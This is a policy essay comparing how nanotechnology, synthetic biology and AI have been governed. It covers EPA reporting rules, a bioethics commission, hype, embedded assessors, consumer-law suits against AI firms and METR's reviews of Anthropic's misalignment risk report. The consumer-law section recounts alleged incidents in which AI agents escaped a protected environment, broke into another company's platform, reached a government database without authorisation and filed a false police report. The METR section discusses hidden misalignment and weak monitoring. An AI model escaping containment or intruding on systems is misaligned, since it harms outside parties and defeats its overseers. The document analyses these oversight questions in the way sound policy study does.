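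The rule requires companies to report only once, on what they make, how much, how they make and use it, how people might be exposed, and any health and safety data they already have. They don't have to run new tests, so a company that had never studied a material's toxicity could comply by reporting the rest. This limited requirement came twelve years after the EPA's first public meeting about a voluntary programme, in June 2005, even though the risk was of a familiar kind and the manufacturers were known.

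Congress changed the underlying law in the meantime. An attempt in 2009 and 2010 failed after Republicans won the House, but both chambers passed a compromise with surprising ease in 2016, and President Obama signed it that June. The amended law requires the EPA to review the safety of chemicals already on the market and narrows what companies can keep confidential. Critics objected that it also stopped states from passing stronger rules.

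Bosso had argued that fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis, and he considered this reform fairly modest. It still shows that a legislature can repair an old law before a disaster forces it to. Nanotechnology was only partly responsible. Bosso reports that the coming increase in nanomaterials helped persuade both industry and environmental groups that the old Act was inadequate, but large chemical companies also already had to meet stricter European rules, which gave them less reason to resist American ones.

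### Synthetic biology: accident, misuse and "playing God"

People described the dangers of synthetic biology in three main ways. An engineered organism might escape from a laboratory and do damage, somebody might make a pathogen on purpose, or scientists might be "playing God" by creating life. Officials could act on the first two because laboratories could contain organisms and companies could check DNA orders, although the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* notes that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on those checks. The third was a moral objection, and no agency was responsible for answering it.

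All three came up in May 2010, when scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell running on a genome they had built from chemicals. The same day, President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review synthetic biology. *New Directions* (2010), the commission's report, concluded that the scientists had not created life, because they had copied a variant of an existing species' genome and put it into a cell that was already alive. The report asked people to stop using phrases such as "creating life" and "playing God", which the commission thought attracted attention at the expense of understanding.

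The commission's main principle was "prudent vigilance", which means assessing likely benefits and risks before and after a project begins and as the technology spreads, and having ways to limit its use if necessary. The commissioners presented this as a middle course between a moratorium and complete freedom. They paired it with "regulatory parsimony", or no more oversight than necessary, because they thought premature restrictions could stop researchers from developing good safeguards.

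They made 18 recommendations and saw no need for a new agency. The White House was to coordinate the work, and seven recommendations came with an 18-month deadline for a first round of action. Among the most concrete were these:

- Find gaps in how agencies assess the risk of releasing synthetic organisms outdoors, and require a reasonable assessment before any release.
- Identify reliable ways to contain organisms, such as genes that make them self-destruct, or a dependence on nutrients found only in laboratories.
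- Teach research ethics to engineers and others who enter the field from outside biology.
- Review the security and safety risks of work in institutions and by amateurs. If the review finds serious unmanaged problems, consider making some oversight compulsory for everyone, whoever pays for the research.

The last of these is the most interesting because it turns vigilance into a conditional plan. The government would consider restricting amateurs if a review found a specific kind of problem, but would not do so on a guess. The plan works only if somebody carries out the review.

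Progress was slow. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, tracked it on a public scorecard. Early in 2012, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*, the government had fulfilled none of the recommendations and had done nothing about seven. By July, when the 18 months had passed, Nanowerk's *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012) reported some federal activity on 13 of the 17 recommendations tracked, including a new White House working group, but none was complete. The four with no activity included risk assessment before outdoor release and reliable containment, two of the measures most directly connected with preventing accidents.

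A scorecard measures activity rather than safety, and some agencies may have been doing relevant work under other names. Still, officials evidently found it easier to hold meetings and publish a bioeconomy strategy than to decide how to contain an organism. The commission had given the White House a coordinating role but no new agency, budget or legal duty, so missing a deadline had no consequences.

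BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire* describes criticism from 58 environmental, public-interest and religious groups, which wanted strong federal oversight and doubted that self-destruct genes could guarantee containment. They were right that the plan depended too much on goodwill, but that doesn't show that the moratorium some activists wanted would have been better. The commissioners had good reason to think the field's abilities were still limited, and many of the moral objections concerned things it could not yet do. An easier improvement would have been to name an official for each review and make some permissions expire if the review did not happen.

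### What consumer law can do about AI

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so, as with nanomaterials, people who wanted to restrain AI companies in 2026 used existing laws, in this case those about honest and fair business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and several state attorneys general sued OpenAI over how it had presented the safety of ChatGPT.

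Four nonprofit groups went furthest by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court on November 12, under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They call several practices unlawful, including building superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the groups filed.

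The nonprofits tie this future danger to recent events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents allegedly escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. It then cites unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Like the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos, this connects an unfamiliar risk to a familiar one, since judges understand break-ins even if they may not know how to assess superintelligence.

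How far the approach can go depends on what the laws require. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. California's broader law also covers business practices that break other laws, and it lets a court block a practice that a company has only proposed. But private plaintiffs must first show that they themselves have lost money or property because of the practice.

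Applied to AI, these tests give roughly the following results:

| Situation | Can consumer law reach it? |
|---|---|
| A company advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it isn't | Yes, as deception |
| A public product injures users in ways they couldn't reasonably avoid | Yes, if the injury outweighs the benefits |
| A company's agents break into somebody else's computers | Perhaps, though computer-crime law fits better |
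| A company warns that its next model may be uncontrollable, then builds it | Hard to call deceptive; unfair only if someone can show that injury is likely |
| A company uses a powerful model only for its own research | Rarely, until it harms someone outside |
| A foreign government builds superintelligence | No |

The main advantage of this approach is speed. The FTC can demand internal documents and testimony as soon as it opens an investigation, whereas the EPA took twelve years to get a rule requiring companies to report what they already knew. An investigation could show what a company knew about an incident and how long it took to notice. The FTC can also act on a false safety claim without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

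Its main weakness is that it applies only to products and promises. Automated AI research takes place inside the companies' laboratories, where there may be no customers or advertisements. A company could obey every consumer law while its systems designed their own successors. And if loss of control were irreversible, damages and penalties afterwards would be useless, so the law could help only if a judge acted beforehand, on disputed evidence about how likely that loss was. The nonprofits are asking for such a ruling. A court might instead stop a particular practice that led to the July incident, which would be useful but far narrower than a freeze.

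The lawsuit could also discourage candour. The nonprofits rely partly on executives' own statements that the technology might be catastrophic, which help to show that the companies knew of the danger. If such statements lead to lawsuits, lawyers will advise executives to make fewer of them, much as fear of a backlash led manufacturers to take "nano" off their labels. There is no evidence yet that executives have become less candid. A legal duty to report dangerous capabilities to a regulator would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying quiet.

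The notices for new nanoscale chemicals suggest when such a duty should apply. They worked better than the voluntary programme because a company had to file before manufacturing, whether or not it had advertised anything or hurt anyone. The AI equivalent would be a notice before a company trains a system above some level of capability, or first uses one to automate its research. But the chemicals law exempts many substances that companies make only for research and development. This is usually sensible because laboratories handle chemicals in small amounts. The same exemption in an AI law would leave out the systems that matter most for superintelligence.

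## Avoiding the damage done by hype and neglect

In nanotechnology, hype helped to cause neglect. American officials made no one responsible for the risk of runaway machines, partly because the field had raised its money through hype.

### From large promises to an abandoned question

*The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, by Lane and Kalil, two of the initiative's founders at the White House, presents its growth as part of a larger effort to reverse cuts in the physical sciences and engineering. Reversing cuts rarely excites legislators, so the programme promised a revolution. *Too Little, Too Late* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) quotes a 1999 brochure for general readers that predicted nanotechnology would change society more than the silicon chip had, and described the ultimate goal as "unprecedented control over the material world". Some legislators took this to mean Drexler's self-replicating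 machines. In the House debate of November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

Funding drew scientists to nanotechnology. The number of journal articles with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that some researchers were relabelling existing work, although better instruments had also made new work possible. The physicist Richard Jones writes in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience* (Jones, 2011) that fields with little to offer except promises gained credibility by association with fields that already had products, which gained some glamour in return.

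The same promises also frightened people. In April 2000, three months after Clinton announced the programme, Bill Joy, the chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that self-copying robots, organisms and nanobots could get out of control, and that people should give up some lines of research. Joy had helped to build the world's computer networks, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to more than 1,750 in 2003, though the launch of the programme probably explains much of the increase.

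If machines could copy themselves without limit, Joy had a serious case for stopping some of the research that the programme's supporters had just persuaded Congress to fund. Many of them replied that such machines were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz suggest a motive: "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible." They admit that this is speculation, and Smalley may simply have believed his chemical arguments. Still, the programme's supporters had promised mastery of matter when they sought funding, but its defenders described a much more limited technology when they answered Joy.

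*Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2004) describes two changes in the meaning of the word. Researchers first widened it to cover anything with nanoscale features, which let unrelated projects share in the excitement. Leaders of the resulting coalition then tried to narrow it to exclude molecular machinery, because they feared that public alarm would threaten their funding. Drexler had an obvious interest in this version of events, but the history of the 2003 Act supports part of it.

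An earlier version of the bill called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. Late in the process, the wording changed to "molecular self-assembly", which, as The New Atlantis pointed out, chemists had already achieved. Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies doing mainstream nanotechnology. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the accusation as "an elaborate fantasy". But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

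The National Academy of Sciences committee examined Drexler's proposal anyway, and in 2006 it recommended experiments. Some years later, The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to those experiments. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) had also ordered a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. But the Act required this study only once, even if the evidence changed. Meanwhile, most of the continuing safety work concerned particles.

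Jones warns against reducing this to a story of dull scientists robbing visionaries. Nanotechnology combined many older fields, including precision engineering, semiconductor physics and the chemistry of powders, each with its own leaders and aims. Most of these researchers had no quarrel with Drexler and took the money that was available. The same sequence can happen without a conspiracy whenever a grand promise attracts funding for ordinary work and the danger implied by the promise becomes inconvenient.

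Trade magazines made the question harder to reopen. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) studied their coverage of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley and found that it had reduced many separate uncertainties to two opposed views. The committee's conclusion, that the physics might be sound but nobody knew a path to the technology, matched neither view.

### Did Drexler's side bring this on itself?

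In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to learn how to build up young fields, with research on AI risk in mind. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, he compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, which preserves people at low temperature after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields had grown very slowly. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s.

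Muehlhauser noticed three things that the fields had in common:

1. Advocates courted the general public before they had done much technical work. This annoyed established scientists, some of whom wrongly assumed that the publicity was bringing in large sums.
2. Advocates were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed, who were chemists in one case and cryobiologists, the specialists in how cold affects living tissue, in the other.
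3. Those scientists responded with boundary work, meaning efforts to mark a group or idea as outside legitimate science.

Drexler's career fits the first two points. His popular book came out six years before his technical one. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a lunch at a Foresight Institute conference in November 1998, where he praised rudeness as a way of advancing science, attacked his critics and declared that "there is no controversy" about who was right. He also called it a national disgrace that health policy did not include cryonics.

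The boundary work was harsher in cryonics. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists called his fellow cryonicists frauds until threatened with a lawsuit, and changed a professional society's rules to keep them out. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this account may be biased.

He was very uncertain whether any of this had much effect. The two fields may have grown slowly only because it is doubtful that the dead can be revived or assemblers built, in which case better manners would have changed little. His two cases are also not fully independent, because the same people took part in both. Drexler was a scientific adviser to Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and Ralph Merkle, his closest ally, was one of its directors. Some scientists may have shunned molecular nanotechnology because of its ties to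 cryonics.

Mainstream scientists were evidently willing to attend Drexler's meetings before the federal programme existed. More than 120 of the roughly 300 participants at the 1998 conference came from universities or government laboratories, a Nobel laureate in physics gave the main address, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum. This suggests that attitudes hardened once there was a large budget to protect. But the Harvard chemist George Whitesides said at about the same time that enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Drexler also joked at the conference that he had never been refused a federal grant because he had never applied for one, so his lack of federal money was, at least then, partly his own choice.

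Money and reputation more easily explain why a trade group tried to stop a study that could have shown assemblers to be infeasible, and why nobody funded the recommended experiments. Infeasibility may explain why nobody built an assembler, but it does not explain those decisions. If assemblers turn out to be impossible, the programme's managers will have been lucky, because they did not find out whether assemblers could work.

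### What hype and neglect cost

Hype can send money to the wrong work. The 2003 Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, and some of the legislators who voted for it expected self-replicating machines. The money was not wasted, but most of it went to materials science and electronics rather than to its stated purpose. The EPA's share was about $25 million, or 0.7 percent.

Hype can also damage a field's credibility. Molecular electronics, which aims to build circuits from single molecules, went through repeated waves of excitement and disappointment. In 1992 the physicist John Hopfield complained of its "excess of imagination" and "deficiency of accomplishment". A decade later Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs seemed to have achieved what its researchers had promised, in papers in leading journals, until investigators found that he had fabricated data. In medicine, the US National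 Cancer Institute hoped in 2004 that nanotechnology would help end death and suffering from cancer by 2015, but almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year. We don't know how much public trust was lost as a result. It may have been very little, because most people had paid so little attention to nanotechnology. The damage was clearer among scientists, who learned to distrust large claims.

Third, hype can misdirect safety work. Hilary Sutcliffe, writing for the World Economic Forum, explains that regulators who start early have little to go on except what scientists and companies say they will deliver. If those promises are wrong, the list of dangers based on them will be wrong too. The Greenpeace campaigner thought his side had probably lost ten years, and it had spent them on a category that promoters had created to attract funding.

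The harm from neglecting a remote danger is harder to measure. No assembler has escaped, so ignoring the possibility has so far injured nobody, but it has delayed our knowledge of the chemistry. A private company in Canada produced the first good evidence on some of it about twenty years after the committee asked for experiments. If that evidence had been more alarming, governments would have learned of it late, and from a company with a stake in the technology.

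While speculative dangers attract attention, present ones can be neglected. Nanomaterials were already in sunscreens and trousers in April 2003, when congressional staff wrote in the briefing for the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that few comprehensive studies of their toxicity existed. The overview gave two paragraphs to Joy's article and Crichton's novel and one to particles. The National Science Foundation had invited proposals on social effects in 2001, but few arrived and it funded none. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the money, and none sat on the review committees. Over its first four years, the programme spent less than 0.4 percent of its budget on social research. This suggests that poor funding rules did at least as much harm as fascination with nanobots.

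Governments can also neglect a present danger even when there is no hype. They took nearly a century to respond to clear warnings about asbestos, a dull and useful material that nobody had presented as revolutionary.

### Warning signs and remedies

Each of the following signs was visible in nanotechnology by 2004, so people could have acted on them then.

| Warning sign | What happened in nanotechnology | Remedy |
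|---|---|---|
| One word covers both the extraordinary promise and ordinary products | "Nanotechnology" meant assemblers and stain-resistant trousers | Budget for and assess each capability separately |
| Promoters make large claims to funders and modest ones to critics | The programme promised a revolution, and its defenders then called the frightening version impossible | Use the same description of the technology in the funding request and the risk assessment |
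| An interested group changes an official question | A trade group asked a senator's staff to remove a study | Let an independent body set the question, and publish who asked for changes |
| Advocates seek publicity first and insult neighbouring experts | Drexler alienated many chemists | Publish work that specialists can check, and recruit some of them as critics |
| Officials drop a risk without saying who will watch it | The study of self-replicating machines happened once | Name an owner and the result that would reopen the question |

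The last remedy is probably the cheapest. In the case of assemblers, it would not have required anyone to believe in grey goo. One scientist could have reviewed the literature each year, and the government would have reopened the question if, say, a machine had built a structure of several hundred atoms and corrected its own errors.

Muehlhauser's history of bioethics shows that people outside a profession can build a field around questions it has neglected. American doctors' organisations had largely stopped making authoritative statements on medical ethics, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. Philosophers and theologians took up the questions instead. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders gave perhaps $10 million to $20 million for things like research institutes, fellowships and a journal. By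 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required a course in medical ethics. Muehlhauser thinks the funders were also lucky, because scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and new abilities such as heart transplants created a demand for ethical advice that the new field was ready to meet.

Responsibility also has to go to people who will see the relevant evidence. The 2003 Act required the nanotechnology programme to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". According to Bennett and Sarewitz, a single representative wanted this included. Congress thus asked for early attention to something close to superintelligence, but it gave the job to a programme that mainly funded nanoscale research. Its managers were badly placed to notice progress in machine learning.

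### AI companies as builders and critics

Drexler warned from outside the federal nanotechnology programme, whereas many of the people who warn of superintelligence are also building it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody can exclude them from a field they lead, so the most extreme risk is unlikely to disappear from discussion as it did in nanotechnology. But some of the most powerful people who warn of that risk now profit from the technology.

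This conflict of interest can distort a warning in either direction. A company that calls its next system dangerously powerful is also advertising it, much as nanotechnology's promoters did when they asked for ethical debate. The same company has reason to play down any danger that would require it to stop. One useful check is whether the company gives up anything by issuing the warning. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people requires little of OpenAI until somebody says where the first limit should be. Delaying a product would be better evidence that the company means what it says. Since neither sincerity nor self-interest shows whether a warning is accurate, governments need assessors who can test the claims and whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

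The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts federal spending on nanotechnology since 2001 at a little over $45 billion, and estimates that investment in AI, which is mostly private, is at least ten times as much. The scale of AI investment is weak evidence both for a bubble and for superintelligence being close, though some people treat it as proof of one or the other.

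Suppose, for illustration, that investors would be 90 percent likely to spend this much if superintelligence were ten years away, and 60 percent likely if AI were only going to be a very profitable tool. Seeing the spending should then multiply our odds on superintelligence by only 1.5, because investors have good reasons to spend heavily in both cases. Revenue is better evidence, since customers pay for work that AI already does. A computer-checked proof of a famous theorem is even better evidence of ability, because it doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to earn.

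Investment can also make a technology more likely to arrive. Nanotechnology funding went to work that had little to do with assemblers, so it barely changed the chance that anyone would build one. AI companies, however, are spending on the capability they promise, including automated researchers. If superintelligence is possible, this spending makes it more likely to arrive, even if investors are too optimistic. People preparing for superintelligence should therefore take the spending seriously without treating it as a forecast.

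Because past hype damaged the credibility of technology forecasts, officials may now dismiss accurate ones about AI. An official who had learned from nanotechnology to discount every large promise would have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The media can encourage this mistake by presenting only two positions, that superintelligence is imminent or that the whole subject is hype. A third possibility is that AI automates much of research but remains worse than the best people at other tasks, which would need its own preparations.

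The damage to safety work could recur in full, because "artificial intelligence", like "nanotechnology", covers technologies as different as spam filters and automated researchers. Both kinds of neglect are also possible. A government preoccupied with superintelligence may overlook faulty policing software, while one that dismisses superintelligence as marketing may stop watching for it.

A financial crash would make the second mistake much more likely. The essay argues that nanotechnology survived the failure of its most ambitious vision because the useful science could continue under other names, with long-term public funding. AI has less protection because its best-known product, a machine that converses, is also the vision used to sell it, and private investors may want their money back sooner. The essay predicts that valuations would fall sharply if the public stopped believing in human-level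 AI.

Such a fall could happen because chips cost too much or competition had pushed prices down, neither of which would show that superintelligence was impossible. But officials might well conclude that the danger had been hype, and companies short of money might cut their safety teams. Governments and foundations can reduce this risk by funding some safety research for five or ten years at a time, independently of the companies. They can also write down now which results, unlike a fall in share prices, would justify scaling the work back. One such result would be the repeated failure of AI systems to improve their successors.

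## Placing assessors inside or beside the research

Assessors can't test a developer's claims without seeing the research up close, but the closer they get, the more they depend on the people they are assessing. Some assessors of nanotechnology worked in laboratories, while others never entered one. A synthetic biology centre made assessors part of its own staff. In 2026 AI companies began trying a mixture of these arrangements, and some of the old problems came back.

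### The design of real-time technology assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment advised American legislators on new technologies from 1974 until Congress abolished it in 1995. It usually began work after a technology had become a political issue, and it worked separately from the laboratories. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) summed up this arrangement as "science proposes, society disposes". The paper called for social scientists to work alongside the scientists from the outset, so that a project could change course while doing so was still easy. Dutch assessors had been feeding social concerns back into the design of technologies since the 1980s, and Guston and Sarewitz wanted this to happen earlier, during the research itself.

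Their design has four kinds of work going on at once:

- Historical comparison: finding out who reacted to similar technologies in the past, and how.
- Mapping: using publications and interviews to track which laboratories are working on what.
- Early warning: following media coverage and public attitudes to catch a worry before it becomes a fight.
- Assessment: writing scenarios of possible effects, which scientists and members of the public then discuss and revise together.

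One of their examples is a porous crystal that would float through polluted air and trap particular chemicals. People may object to breathing in the crystals even if they want cleaner air. If a survey finds this objection while the crystal is still being designed, researchers can first study how it affects the lungs, or look for a version that stays inside a filter.

Guston and Sarewitz also proposed a way to test whether this approach works. The assessors write down a scenario of where a laboratory's research is heading. Members of the public and the scientists discuss it and produce alternatives. Interviews or diaries record what the participants think and decide. Later the assessors check whether the research ended up closer to one of the alternatives than to the original scenario.

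The test lacks a comparison group. Research plans often change anyway, because experiments fail or a rival publishes first. If 8 in 20 laboratories would change their plans in a year without a visitor, then 9 in 20 doing so with a visitor is very little evidence that the visitor had an effect.

The 2002 paper called technological change "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later called his own programme "anticipatory governance", but by then he used the term to mean preparing for change without predicting it.

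### The Arizona centre

The National Science Foundation first planned a single centre for nanotechnology in society, with about $13 million. It then split the money between two universities, which left Arizona State with $6.2 million. According to Guston, who directed the Arizona State centre, the smaller budget forced it to drop two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety, where regulators most needed help. A renewal brought another $6.5 million (Davies 2011, *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*).

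The centre divided its practical work into foresight, public engagement and integration (bringing social scientists and laboratory researchers together). For foresight, its staff used the scientific literature to write short scenes about possible future products, had scientists remove the technical errors, and used the scenes to start discussions. They also ran three scenario workshops: one for a group building a table-top device to detect signs of disease in small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear, one for a group trying to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and one on the centre's own future.

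Integration went furthest in a project led by Erik Fisher, a political scientist at the centre. Ten doctoral students carried out 20 laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Each student typically spent about three months in each of two laboratories. As decisions came up, the student asked researchers about the problem, their considerations, their alternatives and what might result, then raised social or ethical considerations they had left out. The project compared how much outside pressure the laboratories faced to consider social effects, how they already responded to it, and whether the student's presence made them respond more.

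Guston reports that the scientists became more aware of the assumptions behind their choices, that some changed their laboratory practice, and that many stayed in touch with the students. At a 2011 workshop, Fisher reported renewed interest in safety practices, publications calling for clearer policy, and stronger dialogue with patient groups. These changes are worthwhile, and the project deserves credit for looking for changes in practice as well as in attitude. But most of them concern how people did research they had already chosen to do. Also, every laboratory in the comparison had a visitor, so it provides little evidence of what would have happened without one.

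Only one reported result clearly concerns the direction of research. Guston writes that the workshop on the diagnostic device led its scientists to change their research focus. This is the kind of effect the 2002 design was meant to have, and it came before the product existed. But the evidence is a single workshop, described by the head of the centre that ran it, with no comparison group.

CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* names "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision" as the centre's major conceptual achievement. Further down, it lists an internationally adopted definition of nanotechnology, opinion polls, and evidence that contact with social scientists can make researchers' decisions more reflective. The centre produced plenty of scholarship and trained people, but a funder who wanted it to change nanotechnology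 itself would have found little to point to.

Companies were harder to reach than universities. At the 2011 workshop Celia Merzbacher of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, said after checking with colleagues that firms already did much of this informally. No participant knew how far that was true. Participants also doubted that busy companies would let researchers in. Six years after the centre opened, they still wanted more study of whether scenario exercises affect decisions at all.

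### The 2008 citizens' forum

In spring 2008 the centre ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which Guston calls the most ambitious public engagement on nanotechnology in the United States. The forum adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of ordinary people studies a technical subject, questions experts and writes recommendations. Its subject was the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, the sort of remote prospect that Nordmann thought ethicists should leave alone.

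Seventy-four people took part at six sites, from New Hampshire to California. They read a background document, met for a weekend, continued in online sessions that connected the sites, and met again to write their conclusions. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the discussions to 66 percent afterwards, a drop of about 12 people. The panels generally wanted public money to go to treating illness before enhancing healthy people, and they wanted better public information.

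The forum is decent evidence that people with no background in a subject can learn enough to change their minds about it. It is weaker evidence of what an informed American public would think, since the shift was only a dozen people and a different background document might have moved them the other way. Guston accepts that critics had reasonable concerns about the online sessions and the burden such events place on participants.

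No laboratory or agency had committed to responding to the recommendations, and no research programme is known to have changed because of them. The forum produced the public input that the 2003 Act required, but nobody had arranged for that input to be used in a decision.

### An outside watchdog

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, by contrast, worked outside the laboratory and did not need scientists' cooperation. The Woodrow Wilson Center, the Washington institute that later kept the scorecard on synthetic biology, set it up in 2005 with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a private foundation. The project's staff commissioned reports on regulation, polled the public, and compiled a list of consumer products that their makers advertised as containing nanomaterials.

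The project's independence was most useful when its staff checked official figures. The government had listed 246 research projects, worth $68 million in 2006, as relevant to the risks of nanotechnology. The staff reviewed the list and judged that only 62 projects, worth $13 million, were mainly about risk. A centre that depended on the same government for its next grant would have found that harder to publish. Anyone could also read the project descriptions and dispute the count.

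Federal spending on safety research rose a great deal in these years. The project probably contributed, but scientists, environmental groups and members of Congress were also asking for more spending, and nobody can separate their effects.

The project had no access to anything its subjects kept private. Because it worked from products and published grants, it also learned of most research after the important choices had been made. It wound down around 2010, when the foundation's money ended.

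### The human practices team at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, tried to put its assessors closer to the science than Arizona had. The National Science Foundation founded it in 2006 with about $16 million for the first five years. Jay Keasling, whose laboratory had started the artemisinin project, directed it from Berkeley. One of its four main divisions was "human practices", and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led that division's work at Berkeley. He and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted to help decide what the research was for, rather than study its consequences after the biologists had finished.

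The collaboration broke down within about five years, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer, replaced Rabinow as leader of the work. Rabinow and Bennett later wrote that most of the biologists had been indifferent to them. In their account, the scientists would accept help with public relations or regulation but saw no reason to let anthropologists influence their work, and nothing in the centre's structure required them to. The centre's managers complained that they were getting theory when they wanted practical results, such as guidance on safety and security.

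Most of the detail comes from Rabinow and Bennett, who had a grievance, but the two accounts fit together quite well. The biologists expected the anthropologists to provide a service, while the anthropologists expected a say in the research. The dispute could have gone on for years if the two sides had been equals, but the biologists ran the centre.

Embedding does not always fail. Fisher's students asked for less, stayed for months instead of years, and mostly found the laboratories willing to talk. But that may partly explain why they changed so little.

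### What to settle before the assessors arrive

| Assessors | Who paid | What they could see | Who could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona centre | A federal grant of its own | Laboratories that agreed to take part | The funder, or any host laboratory |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | A private foundation | Products, grants and other public information | The foundation |
| SynBERC's human practices team | The biologists' own centre, from its federal grant | Colleagues' daily work, if they cooperated | The centre's leaders |

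Whether assessors should work inside or outside the research depends on what they are meant to change. A student working alongside researchers can influence which solvent they use, but embarrassing an agency about its accounts takes an outsider who can pay to publish. Insiders and outsiders can also help each other, because outsiders can publicly ask the questions that insiders know are worth asking.

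Assessors' funding should come from somewhere other than the people they assess, ideally through a separate grant. Fisher's students could have gone to another laboratory if one had turned them away, but Rabinow's team had nowhere else to go.

Access is of little use without an agreement on publication, because an assessor who may see everything but publish nothing can only advise the host. Both sides should therefore agree in writing beforehand on what the assessor may see, what the host may remove from a report, and whether readers will be told that something is missing.

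None of these assessors could stop an experiment, which was partly why laboratories let them in. Researchers would have told a doctoral student with a veto much less. It is probably better for assessors to observe and report while somebody else, with legal authority, decides whether to stop an experiment, using conditions announced beforehand. Nanotechnology had people doing the first job but nobody assigned to the second. That gap hardly matters for a solvent, but it matters a great deal if the research itself may be the dangerous part.

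### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own strongest systems, so an assessor with only public information would be worse off than the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

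METR still conducted its October 20 review under older terms. The review covered a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

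Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as a best guess, but mainly for a different reason. They thought the risk was low because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning makes the shared conclusion much less reassuring, because the company is working to make its models more capable, and limited ability won't protect people from later models as good safeguards might.

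For this review, METR had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and details of method after the company commented. Even this modest access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

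Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment of evidence they couldn't see, whereas the reviewers in the earlier assessment had seen little but could publish everything they wrote.

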